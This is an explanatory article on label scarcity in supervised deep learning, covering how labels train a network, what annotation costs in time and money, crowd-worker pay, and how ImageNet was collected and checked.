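# Label scarcity in supervised deep learning: what labels cost, what ImageNet changed, and how slowly labelled datasets have grown

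## What is a label, and why does supervised deep learning need so many?

Supervised learning trains a computer program on examples paired with the right answers, which are called labels. If the program is to name the animal in a photograph, each photograph is an example, and its label is a word such as "fox" or "badger". Deep learning does this with neural networks, programs that pass their input through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training these networks takes thousands of labels for a modest task and over a million for the best-known image collections, and people usually have to write them. Label scarcity is the gap between the number of labels a network could use and the number people have the time or money to make.

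Wildlife biologists use motion-triggered cameras, called camera traps, and a single project can collect anything from thousands to millions of pictures. *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps* (Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues, 2020) explains that a person then usually looks at every picture and records what is in it. A network that identifies the animal would take over most of that work, but people must first label a large number of pictures to train it.

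### How a label trains a network

A computer stores a colour photograph as three grids of numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each point. A small picture of 200 by 200 pixels takes 120,000 numbers. The network combines these with its parameters, a second set of numbers, to produce one score for each animal it could name. Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction*, the first chapter of an online textbook, compares the parameters to knobs, since turning them changes the scores for the same photograph. A model is the network with its knobs in one particular position, and training is the search for a good position.

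The search uses only some of the labelled photographs, called the training set. The developers hold back the rest, called the test set, to see how well the model does on photographs that weren't used to set its parameters.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* works through a single training step with three classes: cat, chicken and dog. Suppose a photograph of a chicken produces the scores 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. To turn these scores into probabilities, the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and divides each result by the sum of all three. The probabilities are 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog.

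Next the program compares these with the label. It computes the loss, a single number for how bad the prediction was. For classification the standard choice is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log p(correct class)

Using the natural logarithm, the loss with the label "chicken" is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the label were "dog", the loss would be −log 0.10, or about 2.30. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

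The last part of the step changes the parameters. The program writes the label as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and subtracts it from the probabilities. The result, (0.21, −0.31, 0.10), is the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as each score rises. Training aims to lower the loss, so the chicken score should go up and the other two down. If the scores moved by exactly these amounts in the opposite direction to the gradient, the probability of "chicken" would rise from 0.69 to 0.78 and the loss would fall from 0.37 to about 0.25. In a real network the program cannot set the scores directly, so it works backwards through the layers, finds the direction that lowers the loss for each parameter, and shifts each one slightly. It then repeats the process with the next photographs, usually going through the whole training set many times.

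That last part depends entirely on the label, because without one the formula has no "correct class" and gives no direction in which to move. A wrong label also gives a direction, and training adjusts the network just as it would for a correct one. If the chicken is labelled "dog", the gradient becomes (0.21, 0.69, −0.90), which pushes the dog score up nearly three times as hard as the correct label pushed up the chicken score.

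After training, a model is usually measured on the test set by its top-1 error, the share of photographs whose label is not the model's first guess. Top-5 error is more lenient and counts a mistake only when the label is not among the model's first five guesses. It matters for ImageNet, a collection of 14,197,122 labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the collection and the yearly contest built on it. In the contest's classification task, each photograph has one label even if it shows several things, so a model's first guess can name an object in the photograph and still be counted wrong. Many papers instead give accuracy, which is 100% minus the error.

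### Why a few examples are not enough

The network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had 60 million parameters, about 50 for every photograph in its training set. That set, the contest subset known as ImageNet-1k, has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A network with that many parameters per photograph can classify its training photographs correctly without learning anything that holds for other photographs, a failure called overfitting.

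Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a network can memorise its training labels without learning anything that helps it classify new images. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that a frog might be labelled "truck". A network with about 1.6 million parameters still matched 100% of the random training labels, but it got only 9.78% of the test photographs right, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels, the same network again matched 100% of the training set, but it got 85.75% of the test photographs right. Because the training scores were identical, nobody could have used them to tell which model was useful.

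*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes the random-label result as evidence that deep networks can memorise, not that they cannot generalise, and the 85.75% supports this reading. It is still an open question why a network that could have memorised everything so often finds a usable pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls this "the generalization puzzle".

More training examples can rule out patterns that fit the labels only by coincidence. Suppose that every fox in the training set stood in front of the same fallen log, and no other animal did. "Log means fox" would then fit the labels as well as any rule about ears and tails, and the loss would be the same for both. Adding a photo of a fox somewhere else, or of a badger beside the log, would raise the loss for the log rule. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* says that, for a fixed model, overfitting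 becomes more likely and more severe with fewer training examples.

Cases like the log occur in practice. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) show a commercial image tagger that recognised a cow in an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence but, given cows on a beach, returned "Water" and "Beach" and no cow. They measured the effect using camera-trap pictures from the American Southwest. They trained a network on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites in the same region. Top-1 error was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new sites was still more than twice as high. They estimated that a species needed about 10,000 training examples to reach the same error at a new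 site as 500 gave at a familiar one. That factor of 20 is rough because it comes from lines fitted through widely scattered points.

When Beery and colleagues trained on all the available images from the same ten sites instead of a quarter of the images from each, accuracy at new sites rose only from 80.6% to 83.4%. Going from two training sites to ten also made little difference, which doesn't fit well with the story about the log. They expect the gap to narrow with far more than ten sites. *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* describes a model trained on that scale, using 3 million pictures from 18 studies in ten US states. It reached 91% accuracy on pictures from Canada, but only 36% on the least favourable of the outside collections.

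Augmentation adds variety without new labelling by mirroring, shifting or cropping a labelled photograph to produce new examples with the same label. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, random cropping alone raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.31%. These edits can't show the photographed object against a different background, though.

The more classes there are, the more labels a network needs. In the pictures from Canadian parks that Schneider and colleagues used, the network correctly named 97% of the images of species with over 1,000 training images. For species with fewer than 500, the average was 75%, and accuracy varied widely between species. A thousand labels for each of 1,000 classes makes a million labels, roughly the size of ImageNet-1k. Even at that scale, more labels improve accuracy. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*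 (2020) reports that ResNet-50, a standard image network, reaches 25.4% top-1 accuracy with 1% of the ImageNet-1k labels and 56.4% with 10%. With all of them it reaches 76.9%, according to *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020).

### Borrowing from a larger dataset

A project with few labels usually starts with a network already trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and trains it further on its own smaller one (fine-tuning). The pretrained network already has parts that respond to edges and colours, so it does not have to learn them again from the small dataset. *The Semi-Supervised iNaturalist Challenge at the FGVC8 Workshop* (2021) reports that, on a species-naming task, a ResNet-50 trained from random parameters had a top-1 accuracy of 19.2% and a top-5 accuracy of 36.4%, while the same network pretrained on ImageNet had 41.0% and 63.7%.

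Newer base models have cut the need for labels much further. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) fine-tuned DeepFaune, an openly released French animal classifier, for 28 classes of British wildlife on 42,719 labelled crops of camera-trap pictures. Training on a tenth of those crops, about 150 per class, gave similar accuracy on pictures from outside the training collection and took about 22 minutes on one graphics processor.

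Fergus's result does not show that 150 labels per class are now enough to build an animal classifier from scratch. More than 50 French organisations had contributed to DeepFaune, which is itself built on a network pretrained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. The British labels mainly supplied the right set of names. DeepFaune has one class for all squirrels, so it can't help a conservationist who must protect red squirrels and control grey ones. On the British test pictures, its latest release scored 56.5% when it had to give the exact class and 91.4% when its own broader names counted as correct. Fergus's first fine-tuned model scored 88.8% either way.

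### Kinds of label

The labels discussed so far have been class names, which are the quickest kind to make. *What's the Point* (Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2015) gives timings for several kinds of image label, and the first three rows below use its figures.

| Label | What the annotator does | Work per label |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | Checks whether one given class is in the picture | About 1 second |
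| Box | Draws a rectangle round one object | About 10 seconds |
| Pixel mask | Traces the outline of one object | 54 to 79 seconds |
| Transcript | Writes down the words in a recording | At least the length of the recording |
| Expert grade | Judges a case, such as a medical scan | Viewing or reading time, by a trained specialist |
| Preference | Decides which of two answers is better | Reading time for both, plus any checking |

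The order in the lower half is approximate, because longer or harder material takes more work to label. Choosing between two short jokes takes seconds, but choosing between two long mathematical proofs could take a specialist all day.

Labelling tasks that take only seconds also add up. For a benchmark with 20 classes, Bearman and colleagues estimated that each photograph would take 20 seconds to check for every class and 239.7 seconds to label with masks, since an average photograph held 2.8 objects to trace. Some short tasks also require expertise. Naming a species is quick only for someone who knows it, and Schneider and colleagues point out that labels for a particular wildlife project have to come from experts. Beery and colleagues had biologists name the species and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, draw the boxes, with three to ten workers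 on each image to guard against errors.

### Scarce labels and scarce data

A hand label is one that a person wrote or checked for a particular example. A weak label comes from something that already exists, such as a hashtag or a caption, and it costs next to nothing but is often wrong. TinyImages, a dataset from 2008, consists of 80 million small pictures that search engines returned for different nouns, and each picture's label is the noun that was searched. Nobody checked the labels by hand, and Russakovsky and colleagues note that the dataset contains many errors. Hand labels can also become weak ones. In Snapshot Serengeti, a camera-trap collection of over 3 million images, one species name sometimes covers a burst of up to ten frames even though the animal is missing from most of them, so the label is wrong for the empty frames. A few tasks need neither kind of label because the answer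 is already on record. For example, a hospital can look up whether a past patient survived the next 30 days.

Unlabelled images are rarely scarce. People have put billions of photographs online, and one research collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr holds over 100 million unlabelled images, about seven times the number of labelled images in ImageNet. Camera traps show the same imbalance on a smaller scale. People have classified millions of camera-trap images, but *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) argues that hand classification still cannot keep pace with the cameras. The supervised training step cannot use unlabelled images, but self-supervised learning can, by training a network to predict one part or view of an image from another.

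In other cases the data themselves are scarce, and annotation doesn't solve the problem. Researchers on a rare disease may have a few hundred cases in all. If a camera has caught a wildcat four times in a year, an expert can quickly label all four pictures, but the network still has only those four to learn from.

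## What does a label cost, and why?

Most of the price of a labelled dataset is people's time, and a short formula gives a first estimate:

cost = examples × labels per example × (seconds per label ÷ 3,600) × hourly pay + set-up

An example needs more than one label when a picture contains several objects, or when several people answer the same question about it. Set-up means writing the guidelines, building the annotation page and training annotators to use it. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) also counts the time researchers spend deciding what to collect. Checking and rework are easy to overlook, but a checked label takes the time of at least two people, and a label that fails the check takes that time again.

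### How long a label takes

Bearman and colleagues' figure of about one second to check an image for a class holds only when somebody has already proposed the class. Kovashka and colleagues explain that ImageNet's developers got these proposals by entering a word such as "violin" into search engines. Workers then checked whether each result showed one.

Labelling takes much longer when workers start without a proposal. For the COCO dataset (Common Objects in Context), workers identified which of 91 classes appeared in each of 328,000 pictures of everyday scenes. They checked 11 broad groups first, so a worker who saw no animals could rule out cats, dogs and the rest with a single answer. According to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), eight workers checked every picture and the job took about 20,000 hours, which works out at 27 seconds per worker per picture.

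Bounding boxes are slow to draw because they have to fit tightly. Su, Deng and Fei-Fei (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection*, measured a median of 25.5 seconds per box on Mechanical Turk. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2017), in *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation*, attribute the delay to having to work from corners. An annotator clicks on one corner of an imaginary rectangle, usually at a spot outside the object, then drags to the opposite corner and adjusts the sides. Papadopoulos and colleagues instead asked annotators to click on the object's highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points, which define the same rectangle. This took about 7 seconds per box, and models trained on these boxes were as accurate as models trained on boxes drawn the old way. *Efficient Object Annotation via Speaking and Pointing* (2019) reports that the same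 method averaged 7.4 seconds per box on Open Images, a much larger dataset.

Papadopoulos and colleagues call their method five times faster, but they compare it with 34.5 seconds, which includes 9 seconds for a second person to check the box. Compared with drawing alone, it is 3.6 times faster. Instead of using a second person, they made annotators pass a test first and hid one picture with a known answer in every batch of ten. An annotator who got that picture wrong could not submit the batch. The hidden pictures also take time but produce no new labels.

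Tracing an object's outline takes even longer. COCO's workers needed over 22 hours per 1,000 masks, or about 79 seconds each, excluding time spent checking the masks. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite another dataset whose creators merged five outlines of every object, for a total of 315 seconds per object.

The slowest image labels here are for whole street scenes, in which nearly every pixel gets a class such as road, car or sky. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016), finely labelling one picture took more than an hour and a half, including quality control. Annotators also labelled 20,000 pictures coarsely, in under 7 minutes each, by drawing rough shapes that stayed clear of the edges. These shapes covered 67.5% of the pixels, compared with 97.1% for fine labels, but 97% of the pixels they covered had the same class as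 in the fine label. The coarse pictures supplied nearly three times as many labelled pixels as the 5,000 fine ones, in less than a third of the hours. Much of the extra time for a fine label is therefore spent on boundaries and small objects.

### The price of a million images

The table below shows the cost of labelling a million pictures with each kind of label. It assumes that annotators cost $10 an hour, that each picture gets one label (a single object, or one whole street scene), and that there are no set-up costs, platform fees or repeated votes. Only the third and last rows include the cost of checking, and no row includes the cost of redoing boxes or masks.

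| Label | Time per picture | Time taken from | Hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check of one proposed class | 1 second | Bearman and colleagues | 278 | $2,800 |
| Box, four clicks | 7 seconds | Papadopoulos and colleagues | 1,944 | $19,400 |
| Box, drawn and checked | 34.5 seconds | Su and colleagues | 9,583 | $95,800 |
| Mask | 79 seconds | *Microsoft COCO* | 22,000 | $220,000 |
| Street scene, coarse | 7 minutes | Cordts and colleagues | 117,000 | $1.17 million |
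| Street scene, fine | 1.5 hours | Cordts and colleagues | 1,500,000 | $15 million |

The $10 is a round number, and the prices rise or fall in proportion to it. It is probably too low for the street scenes, because Cordts and colleagues had the fine labels made in-house.

Assuming one object per picture is also optimistic. A COCO picture holds 7.7 objects on average, so masks for a million such pictures would cost about $1.7 million. COCO's 2.5 million masks took 55,000 hours to draw, at 22 hours per thousand. Finding the classes took another 20,000 hours and marking every object took 10,000, for a total of 85,000 hours, or $850,000 at the same $10 an hour. This total excludes the time of the three to five people who judged each mask.

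### Paying for the same answer more than once

People make mistakes, and the usual remedy is to ask several of them and take the majority. Suppose that each worker answers a yes/no question correctly 90% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. Three workers produce a correct majority if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972

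The majority of three votes is right 97.2% of the time, at three times the price of a single vote. For a million class checks, the two extra votes cost about $5,600 and reduce the number of wrong labels from 100,000 to 28,000, which works out to 8 cents per error removed. Going from three votes to five costs another $5,600 and raises accuracy to 99.1%, but each error removed costs 29 cents. It makes sense to save the extra votes for difficult classes, as Russakovsky and colleagues say ImageNet's developers did.

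Voting helps less when the question is hard. If three workers are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. When each is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than a single worker.

The arithmetic also fails when workers share a mistake. Kovashka and colleagues point out that telling a violin from a viola may take knowledge that an ordinary worker lacks. Suppose that 5% of the pictures returned for "violin" show violas and every worker accepts them all, while each worker is right on 94.7% of the other pictures, which is still 90% overall. A majority vote of three workers is then right on 99.2% of the other pictures and none of the violas, or 94.2% overall. More votes could bring this close to 95% but never above it. Because the workers all agree on the violas, a search for disputed labels would miss these errors.

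Something similar happens with bounding boxes. The standard measure of fit is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, which is 1 for a perfect match. *Aligning Object Detector Bounding Boxes with Human Preference* (2024) describes experiments in which crowd workers were lenient, accepting boxes that scored below 0.5 against the true one. If most checkers are lenient, a second and third will mostly accept the same bad boxes, so the money is better spent on clearer instructions and training. For *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), annotators who checked boxes proposed by a model had to accept only those they judged to be above 0.7. They practised with feedback first, and one in five needed an extra round of training.

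COCO's developers counted a class as present if any of eight workers reported it, rather than requiring a majority, because later stages could remove a false report but could not recover a missed object. *Microsoft COCO* calculates that if each worker has at least an even chance of reporting an unambiguous object, all eight will miss it at most 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸). This again assumes that workers make mistakes independently, but a bottle half hidden behind a chair is hard for everyone to see. The paper also estimates that eight workers found over 99% of the classes present, based on how the number of classes found grew with each added worker. That growth would level off in the same way if some objects were too hard for any of the workers to see. The paper has better evidence from a comparison with seven of its authors, who acted as experts. Eight crowd workers together found more than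 any one of the experts.

### Why checking is cheaper than drawing twice

Voting suits questions with a few fixed answers. Two people who draw a box round the same dog will rarely produce the same four numbers, so somebody has to decide whether the boxes agree and how to combine them. Su and colleagues avoided this by splitting the job into three small tasks:

1. One worker draws a single box round one object.
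2. A second worker says whether the box is good. If it isn't, the picture goes back for a new drawing.
3. A third worker says whether every object of that class now has a box. If one is missing, the picture goes back to the first step.

Both checks need only a yes or a no, and they took a median of 9.0 and 7.8 seconds, compared with 25.5 seconds for drawing the box. Careless checkers are also easy to catch. Su and colleagues planted known good and bad boxes in each batch, making the bad ones by shifting good ones, so a worker who gave every box the same answer failed. With that safeguard, one checker per box was enough.

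By their count, the three tasks took 88.0 seconds of work per box on average. Two drawings and a check for missing objects would take at least 116.9 seconds, which is 33% more. (The averages are about twice the medians because some workers took very long, perhaps while doing something else.)

That comparison leaves out rework. The checkers accepted only 4,267 of 6,861 boxes, or 62.2%, so each accepted box needed an average of 1.6 drawings and 1.6 checks, which raises the average time to about 132 seconds. Poor drawings would also slow a scheme that relied on two people agreeing. If it needed two good boxes, it would take 3.2 drawings on average, or about 179 seconds with the final check, so checking still takes clearly less time.

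In a test on 2,000 ImageNet pictures from ten classes, 99.2% of the final boxes fitted tightly and 97.9% of the pictures had a box round every object. The missed objects were tiny, blurred or in deep shadow. Training the workers raised the share of accepted drawings slightly, from 58.0% to 62.2%. Without training, about 7% more drawings were needed to get the same number of good boxes. *YouTube-BoundingBoxes* (2017) divided the work in a similar way for video, with three annotators deciding the class and one drawing the boxes.

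### When the annotators are doctors

Some labels need an expert, which raises both the hourly pay and the number of opinions collected for each item. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the back of the eye, as reported in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*. They paid 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees to grade 128,175 photographs, three to seven times each. The graders averaged 9,774 images each, which makes about 528,000 grades, or about four per photograph.

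Gulshan and colleagues do not report the graders' pay rate or how long each grade took. If a grade took 30 seconds and an ophthalmologist's time cost $100 an hour (both guesses), the grading would have taken 4,400 hours and cost $440,000, or $3.43 per photograph. A single class check in the table above costs less than a third of a cent.

The team needed several opinions because specialists disagree with each other and sometimes with their own earlier answers. When graders saw the same photograph a second time, they gave the same answer on whether the patient needed referral 94.0% of the time. Two different graders agreed 95.5% of the time. These figures come from different groups of graders and their error margins overlap, so the difference between them means little. For the test photographs, where a wrong label would distort the measured accuracy, the team chose the most self-consistent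 graders and used the majority answer from seven or eight of them.

Even a unanimous panel can be wrong, for the same reason as with the violas. One condition the doctors graded was macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. A flat photograph does not show swelling well, so the doctors looked for hard exudates (fatty deposits) near the centre. If a patient has the swelling without the deposits, every grader who follows the rule will give the same wrong answer. Correcting that label would take a different kind of picture or an examination of the patient, and both cost more than another opinion.

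### What the workers earned

Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so a worker's hourly pay depends on speed and on how much of the work the customer accepts. For *VisImages* (2020), a dataset of charts and other data graphics, workers received 3 cents for each accepted box. At 25.5 seconds per box, they would earn $4.24 an hour. If customers accepted only 62.2% of the boxes, as in the test by Su and colleagues, hourly pay would fall to $2.63, because the worker rather than the customer bears the cost of redoing rejected boxes.

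*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) measured earnings directly, using logs from a browser plug-in that recorded when workers accepted and finished each task. The logs covered 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks between September 2014 and January 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

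The average customer, though, paid $11.58 an hour. One reason for the gap is that a small number of customers posted very many badly paid tasks. Another is that workers received nothing for the 12.8% of tasks they gave up on, which took up 32% of the logged hours. The 32% figure may be inflated, because half of the abandoned tasks lasted less than 29 seconds while the average was over six minutes. A few very long ones, possibly browser tabs left open, must account for most of those hours.

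Pay also depended on the kind of task. The median was $8.94 an hour for a group of tasks that included sorting and rating images, but $1.26 for a group that included photo tagging and transcription, largely because of two huge batches of transcription.

Moss, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Is it ethical to use Mechanical Turk for behavioral research?*, dispute the claim that the platform's workers are exploited. Using data from 26 million completed assignments, they calculated that mean hourly pay rose from $5.48 in late 2015 to $6.85 by the end of 2019. They also surveyed 4,094 workers in the United States. In the first of their two surveys, 65% said they were underpaid, but about 60% were satisfied with what they earned. 56% saw the work as paid leisure, and under 8% thought of it as a full-time job. All of the authors disclose an affiliation with CloudResearch, a company that helps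 researchers run studies on the platform. The pay data comes from such studies, so it may not reflect what people earned by labelling.

The two sets of wages are closer than they look, because Hara and colleagues got $5.66 an hour, almost the same as the $5.48, when they averaged over tasks instead of workers. The $2 is what a typical worker earned, while the higher figures are averages over tasks, and a small number of workers did many of the better-paid ones. The $2 is therefore more relevant to whether labelling supported the people who did it. It is still imperfect, because the workers chose to install the plug-in and the time a task spent waiting in a queue was counted as work. Correcting for the queues raised the median only from $1.77 to $2.11.

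*Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) gives a worker's view. Kauffman turned to the site in 2015 after an illness, worked on it full-time and later became an organiser for its workers. The article, written as Amazon prepared to close the site, describes mass rejections of finished work and account suspensions caused by faulty software. Amazon and its supporters argued that the site was never meant to provide full-time work, and the surveys suggest that most American workers didn't use it that way. But Moss and colleagues estimate that roughly 100,000 Americans worked on the site each year, so even if only 5% depended on it, that was about 5,000 people.

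Hara and colleagues found that customers rejected only 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome was visible in the logs. Rejections still mattered to workers, because many customers accepted only people with a high approval rate. Some workers may have abandoned tasks and gone unpaid to protect their approval rate.

### What gets cheaper with scale

Set-up costs per label fall as a dataset grows. If guidelines, software and training cost $20,000, they add $2 to each of 10,000 boxes but only 2 cents to each of a million. The planted test pictures also become cheaper per label, since Su and colleagues had to collect them only once for each class. The saving is smaller when a dataset grows by adding classes. COCO's workers had to pass a separate training task for each class of object they outlined, and only about one in three passed.

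Practice may also improve the labels. *YouTube-BoundingBoxes* reports that quality seemed to rise with experience, so the test images were labelled last.

The time spent on each label does not fall in the same way. At $10 an hour, a box that takes 34.5 seconds to draw and check costs 9.6 cents, whether it is one of a thousand or one of a million. The label gets cheaper only if someone finds a quicker way to do the task, as with the four clicks, or pays the workers less. In *The Open Images Dataset V4*, having people approve boxes from a model took 8.5 seconds per box, so it was not automatically quicker.

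Growth can also force a project to change how it works. According to Kovashka and colleagues, one person labelled all 12,000 pictures in an early scene dataset called SUN09. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the ImageNet contest had too many pictures, over a million, for a small group to label, so they had to design a system for managing a crowd of strangers. That approach would not have worked for the retinal photographs, which needed clinicians to grade them. One of the 54 graders did 62,508 images, about an eighth of the total, while half of them did about 2,000 or fewer. Doubling that dataset would have required another half a million grades from clinicians who were also seeing patients.

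## How was ImageNet built, and how accurate are its labels?

In the mid-2000s, researchers who wanted labelled photographs of everyday objects could choose between a few thousand with reliable labels and millions with unreliable ones. Caltech-101, from 2003, had about 9,000 pictures in 101 classes, and researchers usually trained on 15 to 30 pictures per class. PASCAL VOC, the dataset behind a yearly European contest, still had only 20 classes and 19,737 pictures in 2010. TinyImages had 80 million pictures, but they were unchecked and measured only 32 by 32 pixels. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), the paper that introduced the new dataset, estimated that only 10% to 25% of the pictures in an average TinyImages class matched their label.

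Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had helped compile Caltech-101, began thinking about a much larger dataset in 2006. She believed that existing datasets did not capture how much objects vary. Five pictures of cats give a program at most five camera angles and five breeds, while 500 give it far more examples from which to learn what cats have in common. Existing datasets also covered only a tiny fraction of the roughly 30,000 kinds of object that people can recognise, according to a 1987 estimate.

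Many of Li's colleagues disagreed. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far", and others doubted that the algorithms of the day could use so many pictures. The doubts about the algorithms were reasonable. In the slides of a 2010 talk, *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, Li reported that the best method her team had tried on 10,000 classes was right 6.4% of the time.

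### Finding the pictures

Deng and colleagues took their classes from WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller started at Princeton in the 1980s. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into a "synset" and places each synset under a more general one, so "husky" comes under "working dog", then "dog", and eventually "mammal". It has about 80,000 noun synsets, and each one that the team found pictures for became a class. The team planned to find 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of these synsets, about 50 million pictures in all.

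ImageNet started from meanings instead of words, which avoided the ambiguity of labels from ESP, an online game in which two players tried to type the same words for a picture. A player who typed "bank" might have meant a riverbank or a financial institution. Players in a hurry also tended to type "bird" rather than "sparrow", so the game produced few specific labels.

Earlier work had suggested that only about 10% of image search results match the query. At that rate, 1,000 good pictures require 10,000 candidates, but a search engine would return at most about a thousand results per query. Deng and colleagues therefore sent every synonym in a synset to several search engines. They also ran queries with an added word from a more general synset if that word appeared in the definition of the synset they were searching for. WordNet defines a whippet as a small slender dog of greyhound type,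 so they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". They repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After they removed duplicates, the average class had over 10,000 candidates.

The 10% was too low for some classes and too high for others. Li gives an average of 26% for about 1,200 mammal classes. The figures range from 80% for the bottlenose dolphin to 4% for the walrus and 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar. Searches for some rare animals found very few candidates, such as 107 for the striped muishond.

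Workers on Mechanical Turk then checked the candidates. Each worker saw a set of pictures with the definition of the class and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on the pictures that contained the object. Some workers didn't read the definition, which caused trouble with classes such as "keyboard" in the sense of a rack of hooks for hanging keys. Li's team therefore added a quiz on the definition.

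Deng and colleagues wanted varied pictures, so they told workers to accept an object even if it was partly hidden, surrounded by clutter or one of several. They tested for variety by averaging all the pictures in a class, pixel by pixel, and measuring the compressed file size of the result. The average of many similar panda pictures still looks like a panda, but if the pandas differ in position, pose and background, it is a grey blur, which compresses to a smaller file. By this measure, ImageNet's animal pictures were more varied than Caltech-101's. The instruction to accept such pictures also let in many that show several of ImageNet's classes, although each picture would get only one label.

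### How many votes a picture needs

Almost anyone can recognise a cat, but it is harder to tell a Burmese cat from other breeds. When six workers judged three possible Burmese cats, they all accepted one picture, split four to two on another and split three to three on the last. Deng and colleagues therefore set the number of votes separately for each class:

1. They drew a random sample of the candidates and had at least ten workers vote on each picture.
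2. From those votes they made a table of the probability that a picture is good, given the number of yes and no votes it has received.
3. For each of the remaining candidates, they collected votes until the probability in the table reached a fixed threshold.

The paper gives these probabilities for two classes:

| Votes so far | Cat | Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes | 0.97 | 0.83 |
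| 3 yes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 1 yes, 1 no | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 1 no | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2 no | 0.02 | 0.12 |

If the threshold is 0.95, a cat passes after two yes votes, but a Burmese cat has reached only 0.90 after three. We can estimate how many more votes it needs by converting each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p). The second yes vote multiplies a cat's odds by almost six, from 5.7:1 to 32:1. A Burmese cat's odds after one, two and three yes votes are 2.2:1, 4.9:1 and 9:1, so each additional vote only about doubles them. If the doubling continued, a fourth vote would give 18:1, a probability of 0.947, and a fifth would give 36:1, or 0.973. A Burmese cat would therefore need five yes votes, which fits the paper's remark that Burmese cats might take five workers.

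A no vote roughly cancels a yes. Two yes votes and one no leave a cat at 0.85, the same as a single yes.

As with the violas, the rule cannot catch a mistake that every worker makes. One ImageNet picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, an American snake. The two snakes look nearly identical to anyone but an expert. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the mistake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

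### Nineteen years of work

Before the team turned to Mechanical Turk, Li considered paying undergraduates $10 an hour to find pictures, but at their pace the job would have taken 90 years. Her team also spent a few months trying to have vision programs choose the pictures. According to ImageNet's slides from 2017, the team gave this up because a dataset made by machines can only match the best algorithms of its time.

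Having people check the candidates was faster, but still too slow for a small team. Li's 2010 slides give the calculation:

40,000 classes × 10,000 candidates × 3 checks ÷ 2 checks per second = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

At two pictures a second, one person would need 19 years without sleep, or 83 years working 2,000 hours a year, and that pace is hard to keep up. Li concludes in the slides that no graduate student would want the job. With 100 people working at the same time, the 19 years would shrink to about ten weeks, and with 1,000 people, to about one week.

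Labelling began in July 2008, and ImageNet had 3 million pictures by December and 11 million by April 2010. In total, 49,000 workers in 167 countries went through about 160 million candidates. By August 2014 the collection held 14.2 million pictures, about 9% of the candidates. They were divided into 21,841 classes, with an average of 650 pictures per class. The collection was less than a third of the 50 million pictures that Deng and colleagues had hoped for, but about 1,500 times the size of Caltech-101.

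Little is known about what the work cost. Li failed to win the federal grants she applied for, and Understanding AI reports that the project strained her research budget. Checking 160 million candidate images three times each, at one second per check, would take 133,000 hours, or less than three hours per worker. That would cost $1.3 million at $10 an hour, or about $270,000 at the $2 an hour that Hara and colleagues later found was typical on Mechanical Turk. The cost could be even lower if one or two no votes were enough to discard most of the bad candidates.

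### Choosing the thousand classes

ImageNet-1k, the contest subset, started in 2010 as a random draw from the classes available at the time. Russakovsky and colleagues then removed the obscure ones by hand. No class could be an ancestor of another in WordNet, so the list could not include both "dog" and "husky".

The organisers changed the list twice. In 2011 they added a task in which programs had to locate the object, and replaced 321 classes, including some with no clear position in a picture, such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. The list has not changed since.

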